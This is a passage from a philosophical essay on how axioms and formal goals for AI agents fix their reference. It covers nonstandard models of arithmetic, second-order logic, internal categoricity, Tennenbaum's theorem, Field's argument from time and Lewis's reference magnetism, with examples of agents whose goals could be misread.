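This account is attractive for formal goals because a finite text seems to be enough to settle what they refer to. The logician needs no experience of counting and no shared history with the speaker, but already understands the phrase "for all properties". To an agent without that understanding, the last axiom would be an uninterpreted string of symbols.

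### No complete proof system

Nonstandard numbers arise from compactness, which holds in any logic where everything that follows from a set of axioms has a finite proof. A logic that excludes these numbers must therefore have some consequences that have no finite proof.

The encyclopedia's newer entry, *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), shows that no program can list all the second-order sentences that are true in every structure. Let A be the second-order axioms of arithmetic written as one sentence. Since A is categorical, an arithmetical sentence φ is true exactly when "if A, then φ" is true in every structure. A program that could produce the list could therefore decide any question in arithmetic by waiting for "if A, then φ" or "if A, then not φ" to appear. It could then tell whether any given machine halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

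Logicians work with partial systems instead. The usual one, which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann presented in 1938, adds two main principles to the rules of first-order logic. Comprehension provides, for each formula, a collection of exactly the things that satisfy it. Choice provides functions that pick one object from each of many collections. The system proves that M never halts, which PA cannot do. Another machine, M₂, searches for contradictions in second-order arithmetic itself. "M₂ never halts" follows from the second-order axioms on their usual reading, but by Gödel's second theorem the system cannot prove it.

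### Unintended collections

In 1950 Leon Henkin gave second-order sentences a different reading, under which this proof system proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model. A Henkin model has a domain of objects and a stock of collections, relations and functions on that domain. "For every X" covers only what is in the stock. The stock has to satisfy comprehension and choice, but it can leave out collections that no formula defines. Logicians call the model full if nothing is left out.

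Henkin proved that a second-order sentence has a proof from the axioms exactly when it is true in all Henkin models of them. This theorem restores compactness, and with it nonstandard numbers. In a nonstandard Henkin model of arithmetic, the model's stock of collections doesn't include the collection of standard numbers. Second-order induction is still true in the model, because every collection in the stock that contains 0 and is closed under successor contains every number in the model. In Skolem's puzzle, the countable models of set theory similarly lack a matching between two sets.

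An axiom cannot guarantee that nothing is missing, because no sentence is true in exactly the full models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the candidate "for every X there is a Y with exactly the same members", which is true in every Henkin model, full or not, because X and Y range over the same collection. A version of Putnam's "just more theory" reply is therefore a theorem for the word "every" in second-order logic, though the reply is controversial as a claim about the word "cause".

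### What a machine gains

Suppose Nesov's agent, which searches for proofs about the results of its actions, receives second-order axioms. It also needs rules for using them, and any rules it can apply will be incomplete, like Hilbert and Ackermann's. These rules amount to a first-order theory with separate sorts of variable for numbers, collections, relations and functions. The agent's workings don't show whether it is using second-order logic or that first-order theory.

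The stronger logic still lets the agent prove more theorems, including the one about M, and replaces an infinite list of axioms with a single one. If a new predicate is added to the language, such as P for "the button is pressed", induction extends to it automatically, because comprehension provides the collection of ticks at which P is true.

The agent does not gain the full reading of "every collection". If its proof search determines what its symbols refer to, those symbols fit all the Henkin models equally well. If what the author meant determines it, the author's understanding of "every collection" settles the reference. In that case, the author could have kept the first-order axioms and meant the standard numbers by them.

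### Landsburg's objection

The economist Steven Landsburg made a similar criticism of Yudkowsky in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), a post on the blog The Big Questions. Landsburg regards logic as a mechanical way of drawing conclusions from the forms of sentences. A computer can check a first-order proof without using the meanings of the words. But one has to know what "every collection" means to work out what follows from second-order axioms, so "meaning comes first". On this view, Yudkowsky cannot use second-order inference to explain how number words get their meaning.

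Landsburg adds that Dedekind's theorem needs "a substantial dose of set theory". The explanation avoids taking numbers for granted only by taking sets for granted, and people studied numbers for thousands of years before they studied sets formally. Landsburg also doubts that the newborn logician is possible. Anyone who understands proofs understands sequences of steps, and so already knows a good deal about numbers. (Commenters replied that one can reason in steps without having the concept of a sequence.)

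Parts of this are too strong. Computers can check proofs in Hilbert and Ackermann's system, but no system they can check covers every consequence. The theorem also doesn't need much set theory. Maddy and Väänänen cite a 2013 result by Simpson and Yokoyama that principles weaker than PA are enough to prove it.

Dedekind's proof needs few assumptions, but the objection is right about how the axioms must be read. The claim that they have only one model depends on taking "every collection" to mean literally all collections. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) raises the same worry, that people justify the uniqueness of the numbers by appealing to the uniqueness of a much more complex structure. In *Second order logic or set theory?*, Väänänen (2012) compares second-order logic and set theory as foundations for mathematics and finds it very difficult to see any real difference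 between them.

Landsburg himself holds that numbers are "out there" and that people can grasp them directly by intuition. Even if they can, this would help settle what a formal goal refers to only if the agent had the same intuition or could defer to someone who did.

### Proving uniqueness from inside

A more promising reply to Landsburg is to prove the theorem without mentioning full models. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined two speakers, Kurt and Michael, who both accept the Peano axioms, and asked how either could know that the other's numbers have the same form as his own. Parsons did not want to rely on second-order logic because he doubted that "every property of numbers" has a definite range.

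Parsons treats induction as an open-ended rule. Someone who accepts it accepts it for any well-defined predicate, including predicates not yet in their language. Once Kurt understands Michael, "is one of Michael's numbers" is such a predicate. Kurt can then match his 0 with Michael's, his 1 with Michael's, and so on, as Dedekind did. Step 4 requires induction on Michael's numbers to cover a predicate that mentions Kurt's numbers, and Michael's open-ended rule allows this. Kurt and Michael only have to apply induction to each other's words, without forming any idea of all collections.

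Jouko Väänänen has developed a second-order version called internal categoricity. It states Dedekind's theorem as a single second-order sentence: for any two systems that satisfy the axioms, some function is an isomorphism between them. The axioms are internally categorical if this sentence is provable with the standard second-order rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Väänänen and Tong Wang showed in 2015 that the usual axioms for the natural numbers and for the real numbers are internally categorical.

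As *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) stresses, the existence of such a proof is a fact about finite strings of symbols. It is no more problematic than the existence of a first-order proof, and one can establish it without deciding what second-order sentences mean. Whatever the rules prove is true in every Henkin model, so any two number systems inside the same Henkin model are isomorphic, no matter how many subsets and relations the model leaves out. Dedekind's theorem is the special case in which the model is full, so the internal result is stronger even though it assumes less.

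An agent that only handles proofs can check this one. Button and Walsh point out a consequence they call intolerance. For each arithmetical sentence φ, the rules prove that φ is either true in every number system or false in every number system. The agent therefore could not consistently hold that M₂ halts in some acceptable number systems and runs forever in others.

Intolerance doesn't show which of the two holds, and the agent still cannot prove that M₂ never halts. The abstract of a talk based on Maddy and Väänänen's work, posted by nylogic (2025), calls internal categoricity remarkable but argues that it cannot be used to defend the decidability of formal statements.

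#### The sceptic's rejoinder

*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) argues that internal categoricity cannot refute pluralism, the view that more than one conception of the numbers is acceptable. The theorem compares two number systems only within a combined language that contains both. If one Henkin model has standard numbers and another has nonstandard ones, the theorem is true inside each model but does not apply to the pair, and viewed from outside, their numbers are not isomorphic.

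Suppose Kurt adds "M₂ never halts" to his axioms and Michael adds "M₂ halts". If second-order arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem Michael's theory is also consistent, and so has a Henkin model. But if Kurt and Michael combined their languages and applied induction without restriction, their number systems would be isomorphic, and M₂ would have to halt in both or in neither, which contradicts their axioms. A believer in one true number system will say that Michael has made a mistake, while a pluralist will say that the two should not combine their languages in this way. The isomorphism result does not settle which response is right.

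*Categorical Quantification* likewise argues that an open-ended induction rule does not make first-order PA categorical. Maddy and Väänänen find that arguments of this kind worked better for Dedekind and Zermelo, who were reflecting on matters within mathematics, than for recent authors asking metaphysical questions.

The rejoinder seems weak when applied to two people who talk every day. They already share a language, so it would be odd for Michael to understand Kurt's word "number" but refuse to use it in an induction. The rejoinder is much stronger when applied to a formal goal, because the goal's author uses the English word "number" and the agent has only its own symbols. Until the agent can understand the author's words and reason with them, the two have no combined language in which to prove that their numbers match.

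### Two smaller additions to the logic

The ω-rule is an inference rule with infinitely many premises. From φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, one can conclude that φ is true of every number. PA proves, for each n separately, that M is still running at step n, so one application of the ω-rule gives "M never halts". Adding the rule to PA makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable.

If φ has to be a formula of arithmetic, the ω-rule still allows the nonstandard models in which all the true sentences of arithmetic hold. To exclude these, the rule has to extend to new predicates, such as one that is true of exactly the standard numbers. *Categorical Quantification* argues that adding the ω-rule to first-order logic gives a categorical result, and that earlier attempts succeeded only by making semantic or infinitary assumptions of their own. But nobody can finish a proof with infinitely many premises.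 The rule also needs one premise for each standard number and no others, so anyone who states it must already know which numbers are standard.

A quantifier for "finitely many" requires less than full second-order logic. With it, one can add the axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it. This excludes all nonstandard numbers, since each has every standard number below it. The author still has to assume an understanding of "finite", which Dedekind was trying to define, but not of "every collection". Because the new logic excludes nonstandard numbers, it has no complete system of finite proofs, and neither does second-order logic.

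### Goals about sets

Some formal goals go beyond arithmetic, such as the one Fallenstein and Soares write in the language of set theory. Ernst Zermelo studied second-order set theory in 1930. In second-order ZFC, Separation and Replacement are single axioms about every collection and every function, rather than lists with one axiom per formula.

Zermelo showed that the sets in any full model of these axioms form a series of stages. The first stage is empty, and each later stage contains every set whose members come from earlier stages. A full model cannot leave out a set at any stage, so two full models match for as long as both continue. Either they are isomorphic, or one is isomorphic to an initial part of the other, a result logicians call quasi-categoricity. The axioms leave open only how far the stages go, and Zermelo welcomed this freedom as a source of new mathematics.

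This freedom is harmless for many goals. Real numbers and functions from real numbers to real numbers appear at early stages, so every full model gives the same value to a utility function whose definition refers only to them. If the definition refers to all sets, or to whether some enormous set exists, the function's value may depend on how far the stages go.

The test case is Cantor's continuum hypothesis, which says that no set has a size between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that first-order ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, if ZFC is consistent. But the hypothesis concerns only early stages of the hierarchy of sets, so all full models of second-order ZFC agree about it. Georg Kreisel pointed out in the 1960s that second-order ZFC therefore implies either the hypothesis or its negation, although nobody knows which. Suppose an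 agent's utility is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. On the full reading, the utility has a definite value, but the agent cannot work it out from ZFC.

Many philosophers have taken Kreisel to be arguing that the continuum hypothesis must be definitely true or false, and have replied that the argument is circular. They say that anyone who doubts that "every set of natural numbers" has a definite meaning should have the same doubt about second-order quantifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this dependence with a purely logical second-order sentence that has a model if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. Maddy and Väänänen question this reading of Kreisel. On their account, he knew about the circularity and mainly wanted to distinguish two kinds of unprovability. Zermelo's older axioms leave Replacement open even in their second-order form,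 whereas the continuum hypothesis is open only for first-order axioms.

One can doubt that "every set of numbers" has a definite meaning without doubting that "number" does. Logicians often compare transitive models of set theory, in which membership is real membership and every member of a set in the model is also in the model. The continuum hypothesis can be true in one transitive model and false in a larger one. But the same sentences of arithmetic are true in all transitive models of ZFC, and a set that is finite in one is finite in every other that contains it.

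Internal categoricity extends to sets. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* describes a first-order version by Väänänen, in which two membership symbols each satisfy ZFC and the axioms for each may use the other. One can then prove that the two universes of sets are isomorphic, so the continuum hypothesis has the same truth value in both. Pluralists can answer as they did about numbers, with more reason here because set theorists know how to build models that differ on the continuum hypothesis.

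Proving that a new second-order definition is complete, meaning that its models agree on every sentence in its language, is not always enough to show that it is categorical. Robert Solovay proved that every complete second-order theory with finitely many axioms is categorical if all sets are constructible, meaning that they can be built up by a restricted procedure due to Gödel. He also showed that this is false in some other universes of set theory. *On the categoricity of complete second order theories* (Saarinen, Väänänen and Woodin, 2024) shows that assuming that extremely large infinite sets exist does not settle the question. It also proves that, if one accepts an extra axiom called projective determinacy, these finitely axiomatized complete theories are categorical whenever they have a countable model. For larger structures, whether a complete definition has only one model up to isomorphism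 can depend on facts about sets that neither ZFC nor these stronger assumptions decide.

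## The view that computation or physical time settles reference

Second-order axioms exclude nonstandard numbers only for a reader who already understands "every collection". Some philosophers have looked for a way to exclude them that requires less of the reader. One proposal relies on people's ability to add, and another on physical time, which passes the same way whether or not anyone has a theory of it.

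### Tennenbaum's theorem

In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum announced, in a one-page abstract, that the standard model is the only countable model of PA in which addition is computable. The same holds for multiplication.

A program works on symbols, so we first have to give it some. If a model is countable, we can label its objects with the ordinary numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, in any order, using one label for each object. Addition in the model is computable if, for some choice of labels, a program can take any two labels and return the label of the sum. (An uncountable model has too many objects to label.)

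The theorem is surprising because the order of a countable nonstandard model is easy for a program to compute. The extra numbers form chains ordered like the rationals, so a program can name each extra number by a rational for its chain and an integer for its place in the chain. To compare two of them, it compares the rationals and, if those are equal, the integers. To find a successor, it adds 1 to the integer. But no program can compute sums that fit this order and obey PA.

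Maia (2019), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*, gives a full proof. It uses two ideas, overspill and computably inseparable sets.

Overspill is the principle that any formula true of every standard number in a nonstandard model is also true of some nonstandard number. This holds because no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the standard numbers in such a model.

Two disjoint sets of ordinary numbers are computably inseparable if no program prints 1 for every member of one set, 0 for every member of the other, and either 0 or 1 for every remaining number. For example, suppose every program has a number. Let A be the set of programs that print 0 and stop when given their own number as input, and let B be the set of those that print 1 and stop. Suppose a program D separated them by printing 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. If D prints 0 when given its own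 number, it belongs to A and should have printed 1. If it prints 1, it belongs to B and should have printed 0. Both cases are contradictions, so A and B are computably inseparable.

Now take any countable nonstandard model of PA.

1. For each ordinary number k, some number d records which of the first k programs print 0 within k steps. We multiply together the nth primes for exactly those programs n, so that the nth prime divides d if and only if program n is one of them.
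2. "Some number d records this for k" is a formula about k, and it is true of every standard k. By overspill it is also true of a nonstandard number c. The d that goes with c has information about every ordinary program, because every ordinary number is below c.
3. Let C be the set of ordinary n whose nth prime divides this d. C contains all of A, since a program that really prints 0 does so at an ordinary step, which comes before c. It contains nothing from B, since a program that has printed 1 and stopped doesn't print 0 later in any model. So C separates A from B, and no program can decide which numbers belong to C.
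4. Suppose a program could add in the model. To test whether n is in C, let p be the nth prime. Division with remainder works in every model of PA, so d is the sum of p copies of some number e, plus a remainder smaller than p. The program can try the labels for e one by one, with each possible remainder, until the total is d. It must succeed eventually, because e has a label. If the remainder is 0, n is in C, and otherwise it is not.

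The program in step 4 would decide C, which is impossible. Hence no program can add in the model.

### If "plus" is something people do

In *Computational Structuralism*, Halbach and Horsten (2005) use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how people can talk about the standard numbers. They hold that numbers are things people calculate with, and that "if we cannot calculate with objects, then they are not numbers". People learn a procedure for adding at school, and PA is supposed to be true of the operation this procedure carries out. By Tennenbaum's theorem, a model of PA whose addition is computable contains only standard numbers.

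This requires much less of a speaker than second-order logic does. Someone can add without having any view about all collections of numbers. The speaker also has to accept some induction, but less induction than PA contains would be enough.

Textbooks define "computable" for operations on natural numbers, so Halbach and Horsten can't use that definition to explain which objects the natural numbers are. They start instead from the everyday notion of following instructions for manipulating symbols. To apply the theorem to this notion, they need Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person can follow mechanically. They also need every object in the model to have a symbol, and checking this would require already knowing which numerals are standard. They solve this problem by taking the numbers to be symbols. An intended model is then a notation system,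 such as decimal or Roman numerals, with computable operations that satisfy the Peano axioms.

Horsten later illustrated what this leaves out with an endless random list of physical things in which a star serves as 0, some mud serves as 1, and so on. The list has exactly the same structure as the natural numbers, but nobody could do sums with it.

Maia objects that in the logic LP, which allows a sentence to be both true and false, PA has finite models. A finite addition table is computable, so these inconsistent models also pass the test. Anyone who insists on classical logic can dismiss them, but then computability alone does not settle reference. The proposal also covers only arithmetic. Halbach and Horsten know of no similar theorem for sets, so it would not settle what a utility function refers to if the function depends on more of set theory than its arithmetic.

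### The charge of circularity

Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2012), accept that the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem is sound, but deny that it should persuade anyone who doubts that people have settled on the standard model. In their simpler parallel argument, children learn to count backwards, so every number must have only finitely many predecessors, which is true only in the standard model. The doubter will ask what "finitely many" means here.

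The definition of "computable" also depends on the word "finite", since a program computes a sum if it gives the answer after finitely many steps. Inside a nonstandard model, a run with a nonstandard number of steps also counts as finishing. People whose word "finite" covered such runs would be right, in their sense of "computable", to call their own addition computable.

Button and Smith do not think the everyday notion of a procedure avoids this problem. What people have actually done, or could do in a lifetime, covers only fairly small numbers. Computers have the same limitation. A typical 64-bit adder returns 0 when 1 is added to the largest number it can hold, so its behaviour fits arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴ better than it fits PA. To interpret it as performing addition on all the numbers, one has to consider what it would do with as much memory and time as it needed, meaning any finite amount.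 In a 1981 passage that Maia quotes, Putnam wrote that talk of ideal machines is itself mathematics and so cannot fix how mathematics is to be interpreted.

The doubter also has a problem, because he uses model theory to show that PA has nonstandard models, and so he already takes some mathematics to be meaningful. He can avoid this by borrowing the model theory from his opponent and asking how, on the opponent's own assumptions, anyone refers to one model and not the others. Button and Smith think this is a fair question, but that more mathematics will not answer it.

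Baez and Weiss, in *A Conversation about Nonstandard Models of Peano Arithmetic*, disagree about how seriously to take doubts about what "natural number" means. Baez points out that if people's numbers included nonstandard ones, no formula could pick out the nonstandard ones, because of overspill. Weiss finds it strange to regard "formula" and "proof" as clear while doubting that "natural number" is. Formulas and proofs are finite strings, so someone unsure what "finite" means should also be unsure which strings are axioms of PA.

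### Horsten's reply

Horsten (2012), in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, defends the main idea but concedes that the earlier paper mixed up several questions. Explaining how a word came to refer to something is different from refuting a sceptic. A philosopher need not prove that things too small to see exist before asking how people refer to them. Similarly, an account of how "number" got its reference may use the word "finite" freely. The important question is whether a child learning arithmetic needs to understand that word.

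According to Horsten, a person has to master the procedure for addition, and the procedure must in fact always end after finitely many steps. She need not know that it always ends, or even have the concept of a procedure.

The philosopher Øystein Linnebo asked Horsten why counting would not do just as well as addition. Counting out a number takes some minimum time, and if time has the structure of the real numbers, nobody could ever count up to a nonstandard number. Horsten answers that a child who can count might still be talking about a domain with further numbers that no one reaches by counting. The teacher could add that there are no other numbers, but the child would need the concept of finiteness to understand this fully. Addition is different because the lesson begins with "to find the sum of any two numbers", so the procedure covers every number from the start.

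This contrast is not very convincing, because "any two numbers" seems just as open to a nonstandard reading as "all the numbers". In *Computability, Finiteness and the Standard Model of Arithmetic*, Carrara, Plebani and Martino reject Horsten's account and hold that people single out the numbers through an intuition of finiteness itself.

The more general reply, which resembles Lewis's answer to Putnam's "just more theory" argument, is stronger. If a speaker's use of a procedure helps to fix what "plus" refers to, the procedure does this by actually running, regardless of what the speaker can say about it.

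For a formal goal, the symbol + would have to be connected to something the agent does. Suppose we gave Nesov's proof-searching agent an adding routine to call whenever a proof needed the sum of two numerals. PA already proves every such sum, so the agent would gain no new theorems and would choose the same actions. But on Horsten's view, its + might now refer to ordinary addition, when before it was only a mark.

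### Field's proposal about time

The philosopher Hartry Field wanted the physical world to do more of the work. Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, call this the only somewhat plausible way for the world to settle arithmetic without giving abstract objects an explanatory role. Field considers sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member, with any two members at least one second apart. He makes two assumptions about them:

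- Time is unending, so there is no finite limit on how large these sets can be.
- Time is Archimedean, meaning that no moment is infinitely far from any other, so each of these sets is finite.

By his definition, there are finitely many things of some kind if they can be matched one-to-one with the members of such a set of events. He then adds an axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it.

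If the second assumption holds, the new axiom rules out any model that gives "event", "earlier" and "one second apart" their real meanings but contains a nonstandard number a. Infinitely many numbers lie below a, and the axiom requires a match between them and some set of well-spaced events with a first and a last member. By the second assumption, all such sets are finite, so there is no match. The first assumption ensures that there are enough suitable events for every ordinary number to satisfy the axiom, such as 5,000 events to match the numbers below 5,000.

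This improves on second-order logic in one respect. A nonstandard Henkin model satisfies second-order induction by leaving out collections. Leaving out sets of events would not allow a nonstandard model here, because such a model requires an extra set, and no real events could form one.

Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, objects that the second assumption contains the word "finite". Someone who thinks "finite" has several acceptable meanings will think the assumption does too. If the assumption is true under one of those meanings, it fixes "finitely many" only under that meaning, so it doesn't show which meaning is the right one. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, agrees that his argument would not persuade a convinced sceptic. He wrote it for people who believe that "finite" has a definite meaning but don't see how it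 could, if meaning comes from use and everything people accept about "finite" has nonstandard models.

In *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory*, Berry describes a game between a perverse interpreter, who tries to give a speaker's number words a nonstandard reading, and a realist, who tries to find a principled reason to reject it. Both may use ordinary mathematics, including the word "finite", when discussing the speaker, but the realist may not assume that the speaker has already mastered the notion of finiteness. Under these rules, Franzen's objection loses much of its force. Berry uses the game to defend a claim related to Field's, that if people can refer definitely to what is physically possible, then, given a further physical assumption, the interpreter has no nonstandard reading of "number" left.

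Charles Parsons had a different worry, which Warren and Waxman share. Scientists developed the physical theory of time together with sophisticated mathematics, so Parsons found it hard to see who would accept the assumptions about time without already having mathematical grounds for ruling out nonstandard numbers. Field also had reservations about the proposal: "I sympathize—it's just that I don't know any other way to secure determinacy."

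One could replace the claim about time with a metaphysical principle. Pruss (2025) considers several such principles for a related argument about an ever-growing list in an infinite future, and prefers causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes in its history. Pruss admits that causal finitism is more controversial than the conclusion it would support, which is that arithmetical statements are definitely true or false.

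### Formulas and physical machines

Suppose Field is right about time. The goal formula "M never halts" is still false in the models of PA where M halts at a nonstandard step. The goal "this computer never reaches a halted state" is instead about a particular computer, which runs M at one step per second. Its steps are physical events, and any two are finitely many seconds apart, so every step has an ordinary number and the computer cannot halt at a nonstandard one. Likewise, if the ticks in the button goal are those of a real clock, any press of the button happens at an ordinary tick.

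So a goal about a physical run avoids nonstandard times, but it is a different goal from one about the formula. The computer may run out of memory or break down, while the mathematical machine M has an unlimited tape and never fails. An agent would have reason to maintain the computer if it cared about the physical run, but not if it cared about the formula.

The escape also depends on "this computer", "event" and "second" referring to the right things. Field assumes they do, which Putnam questions with his permutation argument. If an agent were given Field's definition as another axiom, it would have three more uninterpreted symbols. Its first-order description of the computer would still have models with late steps, and it could still prove only what follows from its axioms. Time might settle what the agent's goal refers to, but it wouldn't change how the agent reasons.

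Some work in the philosophy of physics suggests that a computer could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such a computer could run M through every ordinary step and report whether M had halted. Warren and Waxman (2019), in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, argue that even a computer like this would not help to explain why arithmetical statements have definite truth values.

### If the assumption about time is false

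If some moments are infinitely far from now, a set of well-spaced events can have a first and a last member and still be infinite. Field's definition would then count some infinite collections as finite. Somebody might also press the button after infinitely many seconds. That press would be a real event, not just a feature of a nonstandard model, and an author who didn't want it to count could not use time to exclude it.

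If time ends, the definition instead excludes some finite collections. If at most N well-spaced events ever occur, no collection with more than N members counts as finite, so the axiom that every number has finitely many predecessors is false. For the physical goals, "The button is pressed at some time" then means that someone presses it at one of a limited number of ticks, none of which can be nonstandard. The end of time does not restrict the formula about M in this way.

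Field accepts that if his assumptions are false, "finite" is radically indeterminate. He says a claim about all numbers might then fail to be determinately true even though it holds for every genuine number. "M never halts" would be such a claim, since M is still running at each ordinary step. "Formally undecidable" would also become indeterminate, because it is about finite proofs. In another posting, *Simpson query*, Field says that the affected sentences would still be true or false by classical logic, but neither determinately true nor determinately false. A utility function that assigned 1 if M halts and 0 otherwise would then have no determinate value, because of a fact about cosmology that the function's author may never have considered.

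### A preference for simple structures

Participants in online discussions of Yudkowsky's dialogues have asked how a computer could come to understand "integer" as people do, and one suggested that simplicity is enough. An agent that is unsure which structure its axioms describe can start with a simplicity prior, which gives higher probability to structures with shorter descriptions. The standard numbers have a very short description: start with 0, keep taking successors, and include nothing else. Describing a nonstandard model takes extra information to specify where its other numbers come from, so the agent should put most of its probability on the standard model.

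How much simplicity contributes depends on which descriptions the agent considers. If each candidate must be a program that computes the model's arithmetic, Tennenbaum's theorem already excludes every nonstandard model of PA, so a preference for short programs isn't needed to exclude them. If the agent also considers structures it can describe but not compute, simplicity does matter, but the nonstandard ones keep some probability. In that case, the agent must also interpret the short description correctly. Spelling out "include nothing else" requires either "finitely many" or "every collection", the phrases whose meaning was in dispute.

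The argument also treats what the axioms refer to as an unknown fact to which the agent can assign probabilities. That is reasonable if the goal's author had a particular structure in mind and the agent is trying to work out which one. In the button example, simplicity would then be a good reason to guess that the author meant an ordinary sequence of ticks. But if nothing has yet settled what the axioms refer to, there is no fact to guess, and the preference for simplicity has to become a rule that symbols refer to the simplest thing that fits. Such a rule needs a standard of simplicity, because a structure with a short description in one language may have a long one in another.

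## The view that natural properties settle reference

In his 1984 reply to Putnam, Lewis proposed a standard for interpreting words that does not depend on anyone's choice of language. He called properties "natural" if they mark real similarities and differences among things, and held that words refer to natural properties more readily than to arbitrary ones, even if no speaker has ever thought about which properties are natural. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism.

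The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Properties* explains this sense of "natural" with pairs of examples. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being a triangle is more natural than having three to five sides of roughly similar length. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were less natural the longer the definitions needed to state them in those terms.

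### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. Sider's *Crash Course on Naturalness* (2024) uses a version in which a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue.

Suppose an author gives an agent the goal of collecting green stones, along with a long record of the stones people have called "green". The record fits "grue" equally well. From the year 3000, an agent collecting green stones will take newly mined emeralds, while one collecting grue stones will take newly mined blue sapphires.

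The author could add the sentence "emeralds mined after 3000 will be green too". That sentence is false on the grue reading, unless "emerald" also changes its reference and applies to sapphires that no one observes before 3000. This reinterpretation is in effect a small-scale version of Putnam's permutation argument, because it swaps late emeralds with late sapphires and leaves alone everything people have observed. Both readings can fit all the sentences in the theory, but the properties of being green and being an emerald are more natural than their rivals, so on Lewis's view the words refer to them.

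Whether "grue" has a longer definition than "green" depends on the starting vocabulary. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", applying to things that are blue and first observed before 3000, or green and not observed before then. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue and first observed before 3000, or bleen and not observed before then. Lewis breaks the symmetry by requiring definitions to start from the most natural properties. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theodore Sider raised the worry that green and grue might both have only infinitely long definitions in those terms, which would make them equally natural. Many philosophers still treat length of definition as a rough guide to naturalness.

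### Fit against naturalness

The diamond goal depends on the word "carbon", which chemists apply to atoms with six protons. A rival interpretation applies it to carbon\* atoms. An atom is carbon\* if it has six protons and belongs to a sample that somebody tested before the agent received its goal, or if it is silicon, which has fourteen protons, and belongs to no such sample.

| Atom | Carbon? | Carbon\*? |
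|---|---|---|
| six protons, in a tested sample | yes | yes |
| fourteen protons, in a tested sample | no | no |
| six protons, not in a tested sample | yes | no |
| fourteen protons, not in a tested sample | no | yes |

Carbon\* is consistent with every test done so far. But silicon can form crystals with the same arrangement of atoms as diamond. If "carbon" in the definition of diamond refers to carbon\*, an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible should make silicon crystals. The axiom "every carbon atom has six protons" does not exclude this reading, because "proton" can be reinterpreted too.

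On Lewis's view, "carbon" refers to carbon because "has six protons" is close to the vocabulary of physics, whereas a physical definition of "somebody tested it" would be enormously long. Reinterpreting "proton" as well only makes the rival reading less natural, because Lewis compares whole interpretations and adds up the naturalness of everything they assign.

Lewis held that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between assigning natural properties and making what people say come out true, so a word does not always refer to the most natural candidate. "Grue" refers to grue, even though green is more natural, because green would fit Goodman's definition badly. Likewise, people had words for cats and stones long before they had any for the properties of quarks. Those properties are far more natural than being a cat, but if "cat" had referred to one of them, much of what people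 said about cats would have been false.

The balance also allows a theory to be wrong. If the axioms of the diamond goal incorrectly state that diamonds never burn, "diamond" can still refer to diamonds, because one false axiom may count less against an interpretation than a wildly unnatural referent would. *Lewis on magnetism* likewise describes the constraint as meant to make false some sentences that would otherwise be true.

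Lewis did not expect the balance between fit and naturalness to settle every question of reference. How much each counts against the other is vague, and two candidates may do about equally well. He mentions the word "mass" as Newton used it, which Field had argued could refer to either of two quantities in later physics. Lewis regarded this kind of indeterminacy as harmless because the rival interpretations have much in common.

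*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) derives reference magnetism from a general preference for simpler theories. An account of what words refer to is a theory, and its data are facts about which sentences people use in which circumstances. When two theories fit the data equally well, the simpler one is better. Lewis measured the simplicity of any theory by how briefly it can be stated in terms of natural properties. So the best theory of what a word refers to will tend to assign it a natural property.

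### Conforming to a constraint

Putnam's "just more theory" reply seems to apply here too. Suppose we add a new symbol N, for "is natural", and the axiom "every predicate in this language refers to something N". In Putnam's permuted structure, the symbol D, for "is a diamond", applies to a pebble and a coin. The new axiom can still be true in that structure, as long as N applies to odd collections such as the pebble and the coin.

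Lewis accepts that the sentence achieves nothing, but says his constraint is that D must actually refer to something natural, not that the sentence must come out true. The pebble and the coin do not form a natural class, so the permuted interpretation fails whatever it assigns to N, and would fail even if the axioms never mentioned naturalness. Similarly, if building rules require a door to withstand fire for an hour, labelling a cardboard door "fireproof" and reinterpreting the label does not make the door comply.

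A sceptic can still ask what the word "natural" refers to in Lewis's statement of the constraint. Following Michael Devitt, Lewis says that the rules of such a debate favour the sceptic. Any answer uses words, so the sceptic can repeat the question about those words. But an answer can be correct even if it never satisfies the sceptic, and its words can refer because of the constraint it describes.

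Lewis holds that people do not make the constraint true by stipulating it. He thinks the opposite view, which is tempting because language is conventional, gives a better reason for doubting his distinction. If people did decide how reference works, their decision would be something they said or thought. It would then belong to their total theory and need interpretation like the rest, so Putnam's reply would succeed. Lewis thinks people can choose which sounds to use and what to say with them, but not the rule that determines what they refer to as a result. This contradicts Putnam's claim that we interpret our languages or nothing does.

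Lewis was confident that some such constraint exists, even if nobody can find it, because he thought Putnam's conclusion was obviously false. This will not persuade someone who finds the conclusion believable. But the distinction does not depend on this argument, and it applies equally well to constraints unrelated to naturalness, such as causal ones.

A goal's author therefore can't help fix what "carbon" refers to by adding an axiom that means "by 'carbon' I mean the natural kind". To an agent that has only the axioms, this is just another sentence with an additional uninterpreted symbol. If Lewis is right, carbon's being a natural kind helps settle what "carbon" refers to whether or not the author includes the axiom.

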